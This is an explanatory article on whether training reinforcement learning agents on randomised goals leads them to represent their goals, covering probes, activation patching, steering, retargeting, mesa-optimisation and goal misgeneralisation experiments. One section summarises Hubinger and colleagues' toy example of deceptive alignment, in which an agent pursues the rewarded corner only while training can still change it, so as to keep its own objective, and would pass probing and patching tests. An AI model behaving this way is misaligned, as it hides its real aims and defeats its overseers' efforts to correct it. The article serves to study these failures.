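# Does training on randomised goals make an agent represent its goal?

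## What is a goal-conditioned agent, and what counts as a goal representation?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it reward. In the simplest case, the agent learns to pursue a single goal. A goal-conditioned agent learns to pursue many goals using the same network. It receives the current goal along with its view of the situation, and has to act differently when the goal changes.

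An agent that trains on a single fixed goal can succeed by memorising a route, without representing the goal internally. Goal randomisation, or drawing a new goal for each training episode, might push the agent to form an internal representation instead. Whether it does is hard to settle, partly because "the agent represents its goal" can mean three different things: that the agent's behaviour depends on the goal, that an observer can read the goal from the agent's internal activity, or that the agent uses that same information to choose its actions.

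### A small grid world

In a simple example, an agent starts in the bottom-left cell of a five-by-five board, and its goal is the top-right cell. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, which here is the cell the agent occupies. The *actions* are up, down, left and right, and a move into the edge leaves the agent where it is. The agent gets a *reward* of 1 when it enters the goal cell and 0 for every other move. An *episode* is one attempt, which ends when the agent reaches the goal or runs out of time.

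A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to pick actions. It is written π(a | s), the probability of action a in state s, and training adjusts it to raise the total reward per episode. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) sets out the usual form of this total, in which later rewards count for less because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, a number no greater than 1.

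The *value function* V(s) is the discounted reward the agent can expect from state s onwards if it follows its policy. With γ = 0.9 and the best possible policy, a cell next to the goal has a value of 1, since the next move earns the reward. The starting corner is eight moves away, so the discount applies seven times and the value is 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. Values rise towards the goal, so an agent that knows them can reach it by always stepping to the neighbouring cell with the highest value.

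The rule "go up to the top row, then go right" also collects the reward every time on this board, although the goal appears nowhere in it. If someone moves the goal to the bottom-right corner, an agent that follows the rule still walks to the top-right corner and pushes against the edge until time runs out.

### Giving the policy a goal

A goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g), chooses actions based on both the state s and the goal g. On the board, one such policy compares the agent's column with the goal's column, moves sideways until they match, and then does the same for the rows. This rule works for every goal, but a network could in principle store a separate action for each of the 600 ways to pair a cell with a different goal cell. This is one reason experimenters test agents on goals held out of training.

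The value function can also take a goal as input. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) proposed a single network, V(s, g; θ), that estimates the value of any state s for any goal g, where θ is the network's adjustable parameters. In the paper's basic set-up, every goal is a state, and entering that state earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode.

One version of their network joins s and g into a single input. Another has two streams, one that turns the state into a short list of numbers, φ(s), called an embedding, and one that turns the goal into an embedding of the same length, ψ(g). The network then combines the two embeddings into a value with a simple operation such as the dot product, which multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. When Schaul and colleagues used embeddings of three numbers to compress the values for a four-room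 grid world, one number appeared to separate corners from interior cells and the other two together to encode the room.

The researchers also tested the network on goals it had not trained on. When they used a random half of the cells in a small grid world as training goals, the network gave usable values for the other half. In a harder test, they trained it on goals in three of the four rooms and tested it on goals in the fourth, whose cells had appeared in training as states but never as goals. Policy quality there was 24% ± 8 points, on a scale where random moves score 0% and the best policy scores 100%. In both tests the researchers supplied the correct values as training targets, so the results measure how well the network generalises to new goals, and an agent that learns from reward alone has a harder task.

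In the two-stream design, ψ(g) is a goal representation by construction, because the goal can affect the output only through it. Most networks have no component designated for the goal, so a researcher has to search the network for a goal representation.

### Three ways a goal can reach an agent

Colas and colleagues define a goal as a compact description, such as a set of coordinates, paired with a function that measures whether the agent has achieved the goal. On the board, that function is the rule that gives a reward of 1 for entering a certain cell. The agent usually has no access to the function and only receives the rewards. Experiments differ in how much of the description the agent receives, so the meaning of "the agent represents its goal" also differs between them.

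Some agents receive the goal as a separate input, such as coordinates, a target image or an instruction. Schaul and colleagues did this in the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man, where each goal was to eat one particular pellet and the network received the pellet's position on the screen. Because the input already contains the goal, saying that such an agent represents it is trivial unless we mean that later layers also keep the information and use it to select actions.

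In other experiments the goal is an object in the scene. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies an agent that sees a maze as a 64 by 64 pixel image and is rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese. No separate signal marks the cheese as the goal, so the network has to locate it in the image, and only training makes it matter more than a wall. A goal representation here would be a pattern in the network's activations that tracks the cheese's position and steers the agent's choices accordingly. Finding the cheese's position encoded in the network is not enough, because a network that encodes the whole image encodes the cheese along with everything else.

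The goal may also reach the agent only through the reward. Suppose that the goal cell on the five-by-five board is invisible and moves from episode to episode. Until the reward arrives, two episodes with different goals can look alike, so the internal activity of an agent without memory cannot differ between them. Such an agent can hold a goal only in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and only if the goal stays fixed long enough for training to shape them. If the goal lasts for several attempts, an agent with memory can also find the reward once and remember its location. In that case, "represents its goal" refers to something the agent has worked out from its own history.

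### Reading the goal from the activations

Evidence that an agent represents its goal comes in three grades. The weakest is that the goal is *decodable*, meaning that a separately trained classifier can identify the goal from the network's activations (the numbers its units produce as they process an input). Stronger evidence is that changing those activations also changes the agent's behaviour. The strongest is that the representation is *retargetable*, meaning that editing it makes the agent competently pursue a different goal, including one it never trained on.

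The standard tool for decoding is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced under that name. To probe for the goal on the five-by-five board, a researcher would run the finished agent through many episodes, record the activations h at some layer, and note which cell was the goal each time. The researcher then fits a classifier of the form

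softmax(Wh + b)

where W and b are the probe's own parameters. The expression Wh + b gives each of the 25 cells a score, a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The test is whether the probe names the right cell in episodes that played no part in the fitting. The agent's network stays untouched throughout; Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers. A linear probe is deliberately weak. It can pick up what the activations lay out plainly, whereas a more powerful classifier might work out the answer for itself.

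Even so, a high probe score doesn't by itself show that training produced the representation. Alain and Bengio point out that no layer can add information that was missing from the input. Formally, if Y depends on X, and Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y), where I is the amount of information that one quantity carries about another. Anything a probe decodes from a layer, such as a piece of cheese in the image, was therefore already decodable in principle from the pixels. Even an untrained network can make decoding easier. Alain and Bengio found that passing images from a standard set of handwritten digits through layers with random weights cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

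The usual precaution is to train a second probe on the raw input and compare the two. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) does this for an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8×8 board. One of the probes predicted, for each square, the direction in which the agent would later push a box off it. Probes on the activations did far better than probes on the board, so the network had computed something that a linear probe could not get from the board directly. Widening each probe's view from one square to a 3×3 patch improved the raw-input probe a good deal but the activation probe hardly at all, which suggests that the network had already gathered the relevant information at the single square.

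How much we can learn from comparing a probe on a later layer with one on the raw input depends on how the agent receives the goal. If the agent receives it as plain coordinates, the raw-input probe reads it perfectly, and decoding it from a later layer shows little. If the goal is an object in the scene, the comparison partly measures how much the network has done to isolate it. If the agent learns about the goal only through reward, the current observation contains no description of it, and a successful probe is much more informative. The raw-input probe is still necessary in that case, because the agent's position could reveal the goal once it has started walking there.

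In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, navigate grids written as text, one move at a time. They trained probes to decode the contents of each grid cell from activations recorded just before the model began to reason. A small neural network probe was right about 70% of the time, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The neural network probe found 83% to 99% of goal cells, depending on grid size, but it also tended to label neighbouring cells as goals. Its best guess was on average less than two steps from the true goal, even on 15 by 15 grids. The researchers conclude that the model encodes a coarse map in a non-linear form. Some of the gap between the two probes could also come from the extra computation the neural network can do.

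### Changing the activations

Activation patching tests whether the network uses the information a probe can read. The researcher runs the agent on one situation, then on a second situation with a different goal, and stores the activations from the second run. The researcher then reruns the agent on the first situation, but overwrites the activations at a chosen point with the stored ones and lets the remaining layers finish the computation. If the agent now acts as though it had the second goal, the stored activations carried goal information that the later layers depend on. A good control is to patch in activations from a different situation with the *same* goal, which should leave the behaviour unchanged.

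Mini and colleagues ran both versions on the maze agent. About halfway through its network there are 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers laid out roughly like the maze. Inspecting them by eye, the researchers found 11 channels with high values wherever the cheese was. They then tested the agent at the fork in each maze where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the top-right corner. The cheese was always near that corner in training, and the agent sometimes still heads there and ignores the cheese, which is an example of goal misgeneralisation. Across 200 mazes, patching in the 11 channels from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. The difference is evidence that the channels affect behaviour through the position of the cheese, and the 11%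 indicates that they also carry other information.

The language model gave a different result. Arghal and colleagues moved the goal or the agent in the text grid and patched activations between the two versions. Patching a single layer at the formatting text, where their probes had decoded the map, had no effect. The model's choice of moves changed only when they overwrote all layers, either at the text of the grid or at the last token (unit of text) before the action. Overwriting every layer at the text of the grid comes close to giving the model a different grid. The researchers call these experiments preliminary. The goal can be decoded from the formatting text, but nobody has yet shown that the model uses it there.

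*Steering* adds something to the activations instead of replacing them with activations from another run. The addition is often a vector, a list of numbers with one entry per activation, and the simplest way to get one is by subtraction. Mini and colleagues took the activations for a maze with cheese, subtracted those for the same maze without it, and called the result the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector while the agent ran made it much less likely to turn towards the cheese. Adding the vector had no effect on cheese-seeking, so adding a steering vector need not have the opposite effect to subtracting it.

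A probe can also supply the vector. If p is the list of weights that a linear probe uses for some answer, its reading is h · p, and the researcher may want to raise that reading to a level α. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, used the smallest change to h that does it:

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h · p) / ‖p‖²

If the probe's reading is below α, the formula moves h along the probe's direction just far enough to raise the reading to α. Otherwise, it leaves h unchanged.

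Taufeeque and colleagues found that a probe could read a feature fairly well even when steering along it rarely changed the agent's action as intended. They scored each probe by F1, which combines the share of its positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, so that 100 is perfect. The probe for the direction in which boxes would move scored 86.4, and steering along it changed the agent's action as intended in 49.3% of cases. The probe for the agent's own direction of movement scored 72.3, but steering along it worked only 7.1% of the time. The probe for the next target, the closest thing to a current goal among these probes, scored 54.3, and steering along it worked 4.6% of the time. A failed edit does not prove that the network ignores the information, because they changed the activations at one square and contradictory information may have remained at others.

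### Retargeting

Retargeting an agent means getting it to travel competently to a location the editor has chosen, which is more demanding than weakening its attraction to cheese. Mini and colleagues attempted this by setting just one of the 32,768 activations at the layer they were studying to +5.5. The activation was in a cheese channel, at the position corresponding to their chosen location. The agent often walked to that part of the maze instead of to the real cheese. During training, the cheese had always been within a five-by-five-square region in the top-right corner, so many of these locations were new to the agent as goals.

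The edits gave only partial control over where the agent went. The researchers measured this control by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities the agent gave to each correct move on the path to the target, which made long and short paths comparable. Over all the open squares of 13-by-13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either, which suggests that the network also tracks cheese in ways they had not found. Targets far from the route to the top-right corner were harder to reach. The edits also only redirected the agent to new places, and getting it to seek a different kind of object would be a further step.

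Goal representations matter to researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. If a system's goal has a location inside the network, someone could inspect it before relying on the system, or replace it. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, John Wentworth (2022) proposed a strategy based on this idea, called "Just Retarget the Search". It assumes that a trained system contains a concept close to what people want from it, such as the user's intention, and a general-purpose search process that can work towards different targets. The researcher finds both and makes the concept the target of the search. Wentworth concedes that somebody still has to choose the right target, and that the method does not look robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

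Commenters under Wentworth's post doubted the second assumption. One argued that search takes a lot of computation, so training will favour shortcuts, and that these may work only for the goal they developed for. Another gave the example of the chess engine Stockfish, whose specialised rules for judging whether a move helps to win would not help a player who wanted to have as many pawns as possible. Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal, so they would help with any goal in that environment. In a maze, for instance, straight-line distance is useful for finding a path between any two points.

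## Why would changing the goal each episode stop an agent from memorising a route?

While the goal stays in the top-right corner of the five-by-five board, an agent can earn the maximum reward by following the rule "go up to the top row, then go right". Keeping track of the goal's position as well would earn it nothing extra, so training on this reward doesn't favour agents that do.

Now suppose that the goal is sometimes the cell directly above the starting corner and sometimes the cell directly to its right. The shortest route to the upper cell begins with "up", and the shortest route to the other begins with "right". A policy that ignores the goal takes too long to reach at least one of them. To be optimal for both goals, g₁ and g₂, a policy needs different action probabilities in the same state s:

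π(a | s, g₁) ≠ π(a | s, g₂)

A network computes its output layer by layer. If some layer had identical activations for g₁ and g₂, everything computed from that layer would be identical too, including the action. So each layer on the way from the goal input to the action must carry something that differs between the two goals. (If the network has connections that skip a layer, the difference can bypass that layer.)

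This much is a proof, but it depends on the reward penalising slow routes, and it leaves open what form the information takes.

### Time pressure

Suppose the agent always starts in the bottom-left corner and the goal is equally likely to be any of the other 24 cells. A memorised sweep can still find it every time. The agent goes along the bottom row, up one cell, back along the next row, and so on until it has covered the board. It enters a new cell at every step, so it reaches the goal in 1 to 24 steps, with an average of 12.5. The shortest path to the goal averages 100/24, or about 4.17 steps.

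| | Memorised sweep | Shortest paths |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps to the goal | 12.5 | 4.17 |
| Goals reached within 24 steps | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Goals reached within 8 steps | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average reward with γ = 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Average reward with γ = 0.9 | 0.38 | 0.73 |

If episodes last at least 24 steps and later rewards count in full, the sweep earns the maximum reward, so randomising the goal does not discourage memorising a route. With a limit of 8 steps, the sweep reaches only a third of the goals. No other policy that ignores the goal can do better, because the agent can enter at most 8 new cells in 8 steps. An agent that follows the goal can still reach all 24, since the furthest is 8 moves away. Discounting also favours shorter paths, but at γ = 0.99 the sweep earns only 0.08 less reward per episode than shortest paths do.

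The same concern affects how researchers test agents. In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) trained simulated robot arms to reach a red ball that appeared in a new place each episode. Training episodes could last 100 steps, but the researchers cut test episodes to 20 steps so that the arm would reach the ball by accident less often.

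### How much of the goal the agent needs

An agent can take the shortest path to all 24 goals without representing the whole goal. Suppose it walks right along the bottom row until it is in the goal's column, then walks up. The episode ends when it enters the goal cell, so it never needs the goal's row. Five memorised routes, one per column, are enough for a perfect score under the 8-step limit. A probe on such an agent might find only the column. Varying the starting cell as well prevents this, because the goal can then be below the agent as well as above it.

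The network can also just copy the goal information forward. If the goal arrives as a pair of coordinates, the early layers can pass those two numbers on unchanged, and only the last layer needs to combine them with the agent's position. This still satisfies the proof.

A third possibility is a lookup table that stores a separate action for each of the 600 pairs of cell and goal. A more compact policy uses the displacement, meaning how many columns and rows the goal is from the agent, and in which directions. The board allows only 80 displacements, so a list of 80 actions can replace the 600. The rule of matching the columns first and then the rows is even smaller, because it uses only the signs of the two numbers.

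The table, the list and the sign rule can choose the same actions in every training episode and so earn the same rewards. Their actions can differ when the agent is given a goal that was held out of training. Suppose the starting cell varies and the centre cell is never the goal in training. Training never updates the table's 24 entries for that goal, so an agent using the table moves arbitrarily when the centre is the goal. The list of displacements still works, because every displacement that leads to the centre also leads to some other goal from a different cell. For example, "two right, two up" leads from the bottom-left corner to the centre, and from the centre to the top-right corner.

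Holding out the top-right corner is a harder test. The goal is "four right, four up" only when the agent is in the bottom-left corner and the goal is in the top-right, so training never fills in that entry of the list. An agent using the list could therefore fail on its first move, but one using the sign rule would not. The choice of held-out goal determines which shortcuts the test can expose.

Neural networks usually fall somewhere between a lookup table and a general rule. The same weights process every goal, so learning about one goal changes the network's behaviour on others. A network might therefore reach a held-out goal by blending its responses to neighbouring ones. Success on held-out goals is good evidence of shared computation, but the experimenter still has to look inside the network to find out whether one pattern represents the goal.

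### Do diverse tasks favour search?

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), a theoretical paper on AI safety, gives one reason to expect more than a lookup table. It argues that diverse tasks may push training towards a learned optimiser, meaning a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective that it explicitly represents. The paper calls an optimiser that arises through training a *mesa-optimiser*, and its objective the *mesa-objective*. Such an agent would represent its goal by definition.

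Their argument compares two places where the work of finding good actions can happen. Training can do it in advance by tuning the policy, or the trained agent can do it afresh in each situation. They measure this work in bits, where one bit halves the set of candidates. Suppose that there are N situations and each needs a completely different policy. Training has P bits to spend, and it costs f(x) of them to produce an agent that can do x bits of searching for itself. The total work that goes into each situation is then

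(P − f(x)) / N + x

Training has to divide its remaining effort among all N situations, while the agent can use all x bits of its search on whichever one it faces. One more bit of search adds 1 to the total and subtracts f′(x)/N, where f′(x) is the number of bits it takes away from training. Extra search is therefore worthwhile as long as f′(x) is less than N. With one situation, the extra bit must take less than one bit away from training, but with a thousand situations it can take almost a thousand.

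Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model and point out several weaknesses. It's unclear how to count N, since situations can differ in their details but share a general structure. The model also assumes that producing a searching agent is equally hard however many situations there are. It further assumes that every situation needs a completely different policy, but on the five-by-five board the sign rule works for all 24 goals. That rule involves no search, because it compares two pairs of numbers without considering alternative plans. An agent can therefore follow a varied goal on an open board without searching for ways to reach it, though walls would make search more useful.

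The paper also describes pressures that have little to do with variety. Training tends to favour simple policies, and a general method for solving mazes can be shorter to describe than the full list of turns through one long maze. Training on that single maze could therefore produce an agent that solves all mazes. However, a penalty on computing time favours ready-made shortcuts over search. Training also changes a network in small steps, so it may never find a search algorithm that only helps once most of its parts are in place. On this account, variety makes search more likely but is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

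### Internalising a goal and modelling it

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two ways the rewarded objective can end up inside a mesa-optimiser. In *internalisation*, training adjusts the mesa-objective until it matches the rewarded objective. In *modelling*, the agent has information about the rewarded objective as part of its picture of the world, as it might about walls, but its own objective may be different. Internalised information comes from changes to the weights during training, whereas modelled information can also come from what the agent observes.

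The agent's weights stop changing after training, so it has to get each episode's goal from its input or memory. Training can teach the agent a rule that applies in every episode, such as "go to whichever cell the input indicates". An agent could have a perfect description of the current goal and still lack that rule.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate a more worrying case with a three-by-three grid. The agent is rewarded for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B in as many of five episodes as possible. Training can change the agent after each of the first two episodes but not later, and the agent knows this. If it goes to B in the first episode, training changes its objective to A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two episodes, its objective survives and it can go to B in the remaining three. They call this *deceptive alignment*.

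During the first two episodes, this agent represents A and uses the representation to choose its actions, so it would pass both a probing test and an activation-patching test, even though it pursues A only as a means to B. Hubinger and colleagues think it plausible that enough training on diverse tasks will eventually force an agent to represent the rewarded objective fully, but they do not think this guarantees that the agent will adopt that objective. The example assumes an agent that understands its own training and has an objective spanning several episodes, neither of which the five-by-five board would require.

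### A theorem about world models

Richens, Abel and colleagues later proved, in *General agents contain world models* (2025), that an agent must learn about its environment to be competent at varied goals. They showed that an observer can reconstruct a model of the environment from the choices of any sufficiently capable goal-conditioned agent. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that "world model" can refer to anything from a learned simulator to a video generator. Richens and colleagues use the term for a set of estimates of P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.

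The theorem applies to environments with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state and doesn't choose at random. Its goals are sequences of sub-goals, such as "reach this cell, then make this move", or a choice between several such sequences. The *depth* n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible policy. The observer can then estimate each transition probability P with an error of at most

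√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For an action that works half the time and an agent with δ = 0.1, the maximum error falls from about 0.11 at depth 51 to about 0.03 at depth 501. Agents that can handle longer sequences of sub-goals must therefore contain more accurate models.

In the proof, the agent faces a series of bets. Suppose moving right from one slippery cell works only 70% of the time. The agent has to try that move 100 times, and its first action determines which outcome counts as success. If it starts with "up", the move must work at most k times, and if it starts with "right", the move must work more than k times. A capable agent will choose "right" when k is small and "up" when k is large, switching at around k = 70. We can therefore infer the 70% probability from the switching point without looking inside the agent.

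Richens and colleagues tested a version of this procedure on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error in the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals, even though they failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state or choose actions at random, although the estimates from random agents are less accurate.

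In the theorem, an observer who knows the agent's goal uses it, together with the agent's choices, to work out the environment. The result therefore places no constraint on how the agent encodes the goal. It also holds for any architecture, so an enormous lookup table with the right entries would count as containing a world model. Richens and colleagues stress that they have proved that the policy contains the model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

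The theorem also gives no useful limit on the error in most experiments with randomised goals, where the agent has to reach a single cell. That is a goal of depth 1, and the formula divides by zero at n = 1. Richens and colleagues proved separately that an agent can be optimal at goals that concern only the next step without containing any information about the transition probabilities. Neither result establishes what an agent must learn to reach one distant cell.

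### Early tests of diverse training

In 2020, researchers tested whether variety in training produces clearer internal features. They used CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies to collect a coin at the end. The researchers had found features in the network's middle layer that responded to recognisable objects such as coins and buzzsaws. They proposed the *diversity hypothesis*, which states that features people can interpret tend to arise at a given level of abstraction if and only if training is diverse enough at that level. In CoinRun, the clearest features responded to objects, which the level generator rearranges.

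To test the hypothesis, they trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels, with two agents for each number of levels. For each agent, two researchers separately judged whether each of eight features consistently picked out the same kind of object and affected the agent's predictions in a sensible way. On average, they rated no more than 20% of the features as interpretable for agents trained on up to 1,000 levels, but about 84% for agents trained on 30,000 or more. As the number of training levels rose from 100 to 100,000, the share of unseen levels that the agents completed rose from about 63% to 99%.

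The ratings were noisy. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The raters could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. The researchers considered the hypothesis highly unproven.

They had better evidence that the agent used at least one of these features. When they edited an agent's weights to try to stop it detecting buzzsaws, it lost 12.76% of levels to them, up from 0.37%, while its other failures hardly changed. The unedited agent lost 32.20% of levels to buzzsaws when they were made invisible, so the edited agent must have had other ways of detecting them.

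For goal randomisation, the main limitation is that the layout varied but the coin was always at the end of the level. Later experimenters found that agents trained this way often run to the end and miss a coin placed elsewhere. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) also varied the number of training levels, for agents that share an environment. With more levels, it reports better scores on unseen levels and usually worse scores on the training levels, which is evidence about the agents' behaviour but not about their internal features.

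A year before the CoinRun work, Dai and colleagues looked at a different kind of variety in their robot-arm study. The ball's position was random for every agent, but for some agents the researchers also randomised the colours and textures of everything except the ball, a technique called visual domain randomisation. They reported that these agents had more "entangled" representations, which seems to be the opposite of what the diversity hypothesis predicts.

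A disentangled representation normally keeps each factor, such as colour or position, in its own part of the activations, as *Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning* explains. Dai and colleagues instead used entanglement to mean how far the activations overlapped when they changed the scene's appearance, for example by dimming the lights or adding another object. A high score means that the network responds similarly to the altered scenes. For the Jaco arm, one of two models in the study, when the agent also received readings from its joints, the score in the network's memory layer was 1.37 with visual randomisation and 0.66 without it. The network had learned to disregard irrelevant changes in appearance, which is compatible with a clear representation of the ball.

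Dai and colleagues had also expected visual randomisation to spread information across more of the network, so that removing any one channel would do less damage. Their results did not support this.

The study had no agents trained with a fixed ball, so it cannot show what randomising the ball's position did to the network. It does show that agents can fail to learn to tell the ball from other red objects when only its position varies. Jaco agents trained without visual randomisation reached the ball in 99.5% of tests, but success fell to about 26% when the researchers added a red cube of the same width. These agents appear to have learned to look for a large patch of red. Agents with visual randomisation and joint readings reached the ball in 97% of tests with the cube present.

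## How much must the goal vary, and in what respects, before the agent follows it?

CoinRun training varies the layout of the levels but keeps the coin at the right-hand end, so an agent that learns to go right does as well as one that learns to get the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) tested agents trained this way on levels with the coin somewhere else. The agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

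### Goal misgeneralisation

Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*. In a situation unlike those in training, the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue a *proxy goal*, one that coincided with the rewarded goal during training but now differs from it. They contrast this with a capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck or wanders.

Suppose an agent always trained with the goal in the top-right corner of the five-by-five board. If it can reach that corner from any cell, and still goes there after someone moves the goal, it has misgeneralised its goal. If it only memorised one route and moves at random when it starts from a different cell, its capabilities have failed to generalise.

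In goal misgeneralisation, the agent scores badly on a correct reward function. This differs from the failure caused by a badly chosen reward, where the agent scores well while doing something its designers did not want.

Langosco and colleagues give two conditions for goal misgeneralisation. Training must vary enough for the agent to learn skills that work in new places, because otherwise it tends to memorise sequences of actions. There must also be a proxy that correlates with the reward during training but not afterwards. The agent could still learn the intended goal under these conditions, but the researchers expect it to learn a proxy when the proxy is easier to detect or offers more frequent feedback. Varying everything except the goal can therefore produce an agent that navigates new places well but goes to the wrong location.

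The researchers compare two explanations of an agent's path to tell whether it is misdirected or aimless. In the "agent" explanation, the path heads for a particular cell, with some random moves. In the "device" explanation, the path has no destination and comes from a fixed table that gives an action for whatever is directly ahead, such as a wall or an empty square. The researchers calculate how probable the path is under each explanation, averaging over all possible destinations for the first and all possible tables for the second. They call the behaviour goal misgeneralisation when the reward is low but the agent explanation fits better.

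The test for goal-directedness was tried on rule-generated paths in a 20-by-20 grid. The agent explanation had a probability of 0.9999 when the path led straight to the goal's old position, and 0.0674 when the path wandered until it happened to cross a memorised route. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. A policy can also pass the test with one destination fixed in its weights, so being goal-directed in this sense does not require representing the current goal.

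### Moving the coin

In the main CoinRun experiment, Langosco and colleagues placed the coin against the wall at the right end of every training level. Collecting it ended the episode and earned a reward of 10, the only reward available. In the test levels, they put the coin at a random place the agent could reach.

They then trained a series of agents with the coin placed at random in some share of the training levels. For each agent, they measured how often it missed the coin and went to the end of the level. They counted cases where it died or got stuck separately, to avoid mistaking clumsiness for a wrong goal.

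An agent that ignores coins will still run into some by accident. To set a baseline for this, the researchers measured how often an agent would have hit a coin that it could not see. Even agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level did slightly better than this baseline, so the visible coin had some influence on them.

Placing the reward randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failures, and higher rates reduced them further. The standard training set in these experiments had 100,000 levels, so even 2% meant 2,000 levels in which running to the end could miss the reward.

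The researchers described the original agents' goal as "go right", but the agents could also have been heading for something else, such as the end wall. To distinguish these two goals, the researchers built levels in which the agent could pass through the end wall. The agent kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

The agent's network has a second output, the critic, which estimates the value function and guides the training of the part that chooses actions. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, where the coin had usually been. Across 950 images from different stages of the levels, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to these estimates. The two outputs had therefore learned different proxies, and anyone who inferred the agent's goal from its value estimates would have predicted its behaviour wrongly.

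The interpretable features found in CoinRun agents in 2020 do not prevent this failure. When the coin was not at the end of the level, an agent with a coin feature also ran to the end unless it bumped into the coin on the way.

### Moving the cheese

Langosco and colleagues found the same failure in a maze game where the agent, a mouse, has to reach a piece of cheese. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, the agent went to that corner in testing and ignored cheese elsewhere.

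They then let the cheese vary within a region around the corner, from size 1 (the corner alone) to size 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better in mazes with the cheese anywhere, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The agent that Mini and colleagues studied is one example of an agent that still used this proxy.

Changing 2% of levels had a large effect in CoinRun, while moving the cheese in nearly every maze had little effect, but the two experiments varied different things. The CoinRun experiment varied how often the coin moved, and when it moved it could be anywhere in the level. The maze experiment varied how far the cheese moved, so when the region was small, the cheese could be in many positions, but all of them were near the corner.

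How the goal varies affects what the agent loses by following the proxy. A CoinRun agent that runs past the coin can lose the entire reward. A maze agent that first goes to the corner and then looks for cheese nearby loses only the time the detour takes. The discount factor in these experiments was 0.999, so ten extra steps reduce the value of the reward by about 1%. Training therefore only weakly favours "look for cheese" over "go to the corner, then look for cheese".

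The tests also differed in difficulty. After training with 2% random placement, a CoinRun agent had already seen coins in all parts of a level, so the test levels were new but similar in kind to the training levels. Most of the cheese positions in the maze test were outside the training region, so the maze agents had to extend what they had learned to parts of the maze that had never contained a goal, much like the network Schaul and colleagues tested on a room with no training goals.

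Later experiments with mazes show that 2% is not a general rule of thumb, although these differences would make it look like one, provided that the goal can appear anywhere.

### How rare can informative levels be?

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies training sets with few *distinguishing* levels, which are levels where an agent can pursue the proxy perfectly and still fall short on the true goal. A maze is usually distinguishing if the cheese (the goal) is away from the corner (the proxy), but not if the cheese is in the corner, because an agent that goes to the corner then also reaches the cheese.

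Let α be the share of training levels that are distinguishing, and suppose each episode's total reward is between 0 and 1. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most α. If 1% of levels are distinguishing, an agent that ignores the cheese in every level can be within 0.01 of the best possible average.

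Training never finds an exactly optimal policy, so suppose it stops at a policy within ε of the best average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α ≤ ε, training could stop at a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly after training and does badly on the true goal. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible. Whether it happens depends on which policies are easiest for the network to learn.

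To see when it happens, they built three grid-world tasks, two of them close to tasks from Langosco and colleagues:

- In *Cheese in the Corner*, the cheese is in the top-left corner of the maze in ordinary levels and elsewhere in distinguishing levels.
- In *Cheese on a Dish*, the maze also contains a dish. Ordinary levels have the cheese on the dish, and distinguishing levels have them apart.
- In *Keys and Chests*, the agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, and only opening a chest earns a reward. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so it pays to collect every key. Distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, and most of the keys are useless.

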